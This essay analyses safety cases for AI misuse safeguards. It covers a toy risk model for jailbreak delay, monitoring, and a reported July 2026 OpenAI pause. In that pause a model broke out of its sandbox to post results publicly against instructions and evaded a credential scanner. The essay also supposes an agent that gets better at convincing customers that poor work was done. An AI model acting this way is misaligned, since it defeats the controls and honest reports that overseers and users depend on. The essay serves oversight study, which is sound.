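The developer first measures how much the safeguards slow people down. Experts write a set of requests that represent the help a novice would need, and paid testers try to get useful answers. The developer plots the number of requests each tester gets answered against the time spent. Account bans would keep interrupting the tests, so the developer lets banned testers continue and adds the time they would have lost, which a second team estimates separately. To avoid overestimating the delay, the testers should be more skilled than a typical novice, have at least the same resources, and have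 no financial interest in the assistant's release.

The developer then turns this delay into an estimate of risk. Let *a* be the number of attempts at harm each year and *D* the expected damage from a successful one. Let *f*(*t*) describe how the time *t* that people are willing to spend is distributed, and *p*(*t*) be the chance of success after spending that time. The expected harm per year is

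*R* = *a* *D* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds. The safeguards reduce this risk by delaying people. Someone who needed time *t* without safeguards needs *t* + *E* with them, where *E* is the time spent getting past them, and fewer people are willing to persist that long.

Suppose, for illustration, that anyone who works with the unprotected assistant for at least three months has a 2% chance of success, and anyone who stops earlier has none. Each year, 100 people would work for at least three months, but only 10 would work for at least six. If the safeguards add three months to the time needed, expected successes fall from 2 a year to 0.2. If 0.1 of those would have happened without the assistant, the assistant adds 0.1 a year, which is below the developer's assumed limit of 0.5.

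After release, the testers keep looking for weaknesses, including any that outsiders have made public, and the developer recalculates the risk. Suppose they find a weakness that cuts the delay from three months to one, and that 40 people would work for four months. The expected number of successes rises to 0.8 and the added risk to 0.7, above the limit. The developer has to suspend its claim that the safeguards are sufficient, and repair them or restrict access. Ideally, it acts on a forecast before the risk exceeds the limit.

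*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* tests whether its one-month reaction time is fast enough by simulating a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. People already trying to cause harm then progress faster but still need time, and in the example simulation the risk takes three months to cross the limit. A developer that needs one month to respond could therefore take up to two months to notice the failure.

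This result depends on the assumption that the failure doesn't change how many people try or when they start. A well-publicised failure could attract more people, so the risk would cross the limit sooner. A month would also be far too long if someone could cause the harm within days, and the paper leaves such cases as an open problem. It describes its risk calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

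Testing the safeguards continuously also wouldn't reveal that the assistant had become more capable. The estimate of *p*(*t*) comes partly from capability tests before release. If a better scaffold raises the chance of success from 2% to 8%, the expected number of successes rises from 0.2 to 0.8, even though the safeguards still cause a three-month delay and the testers' curves might not change. The developer therefore has to repeat the capability tests too.

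### OpenAI's pause in internal use

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had paused internal access to its long-horizon model after incidents during use. In one internal test, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. In another case, the model deliberately got around a scanner that had blocked it from using a credential.

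Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause the session for the user to review.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after access resumed.

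The replays are good evidence that the monitor helps with problems OpenAI had already seen, but weaker evidence that it helps with new ones. OpenAI did not publish the numbers. The model could also behave differently on each run, so a replay without misbehaviour doesn't prove that the safeguards prevented it. OpenAI has since adjusted the monitor to interrupt users less often. Each adjustment could weaken it, so the original replays can't establish that the current version works as well as the one they tested.

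OpenAI does not describe setting a threshold in advance. The pause seems to have depended on people noticing the incidents and judging them serious. With millions of sessions a day, a developer would need to decide beforehand which events, and how many, should stop deployment.

### Delay, missing reports and harm that cannot be undone

A pause prevents further harm but doesn't undo harm that has already happened. OpenAI quickly closed the model's post on GitHub, but other people had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries in the benchmark used the method it described. The model had revealed only a faster way to train a small language model, but closing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had published dangerous information. An alarm for this kind of harm is useful only if it responds to an earlier warning sign and the developer can act before the harm occurs.

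Monitoring also depends on people reporting what goes wrong. If customers report only one incident in five, 10 reports a week mean 50 incidents. If the number of incidents then doubles and the reporting rate halves, the company still gets 10 reports a week and has no warning that anything has changed. A single update could cause both changes by making the agent worse at its work but better at convincing customers that it did the work properly. People who misuse a model have no reason to report that it helped them. The company can look for unreported incidents by checking a random sample of sessions, if it has access to them and its reviewers can recognise an incident.

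A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't have that access, and few of the people running copies will send it reports. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* covers only safeguards on an assistant that the developer runs itself. With open weights, a public incident might still show that a claim in the safety case was false. The developer could then withdraw the claim and warn people, but it couldn't pause the copies.
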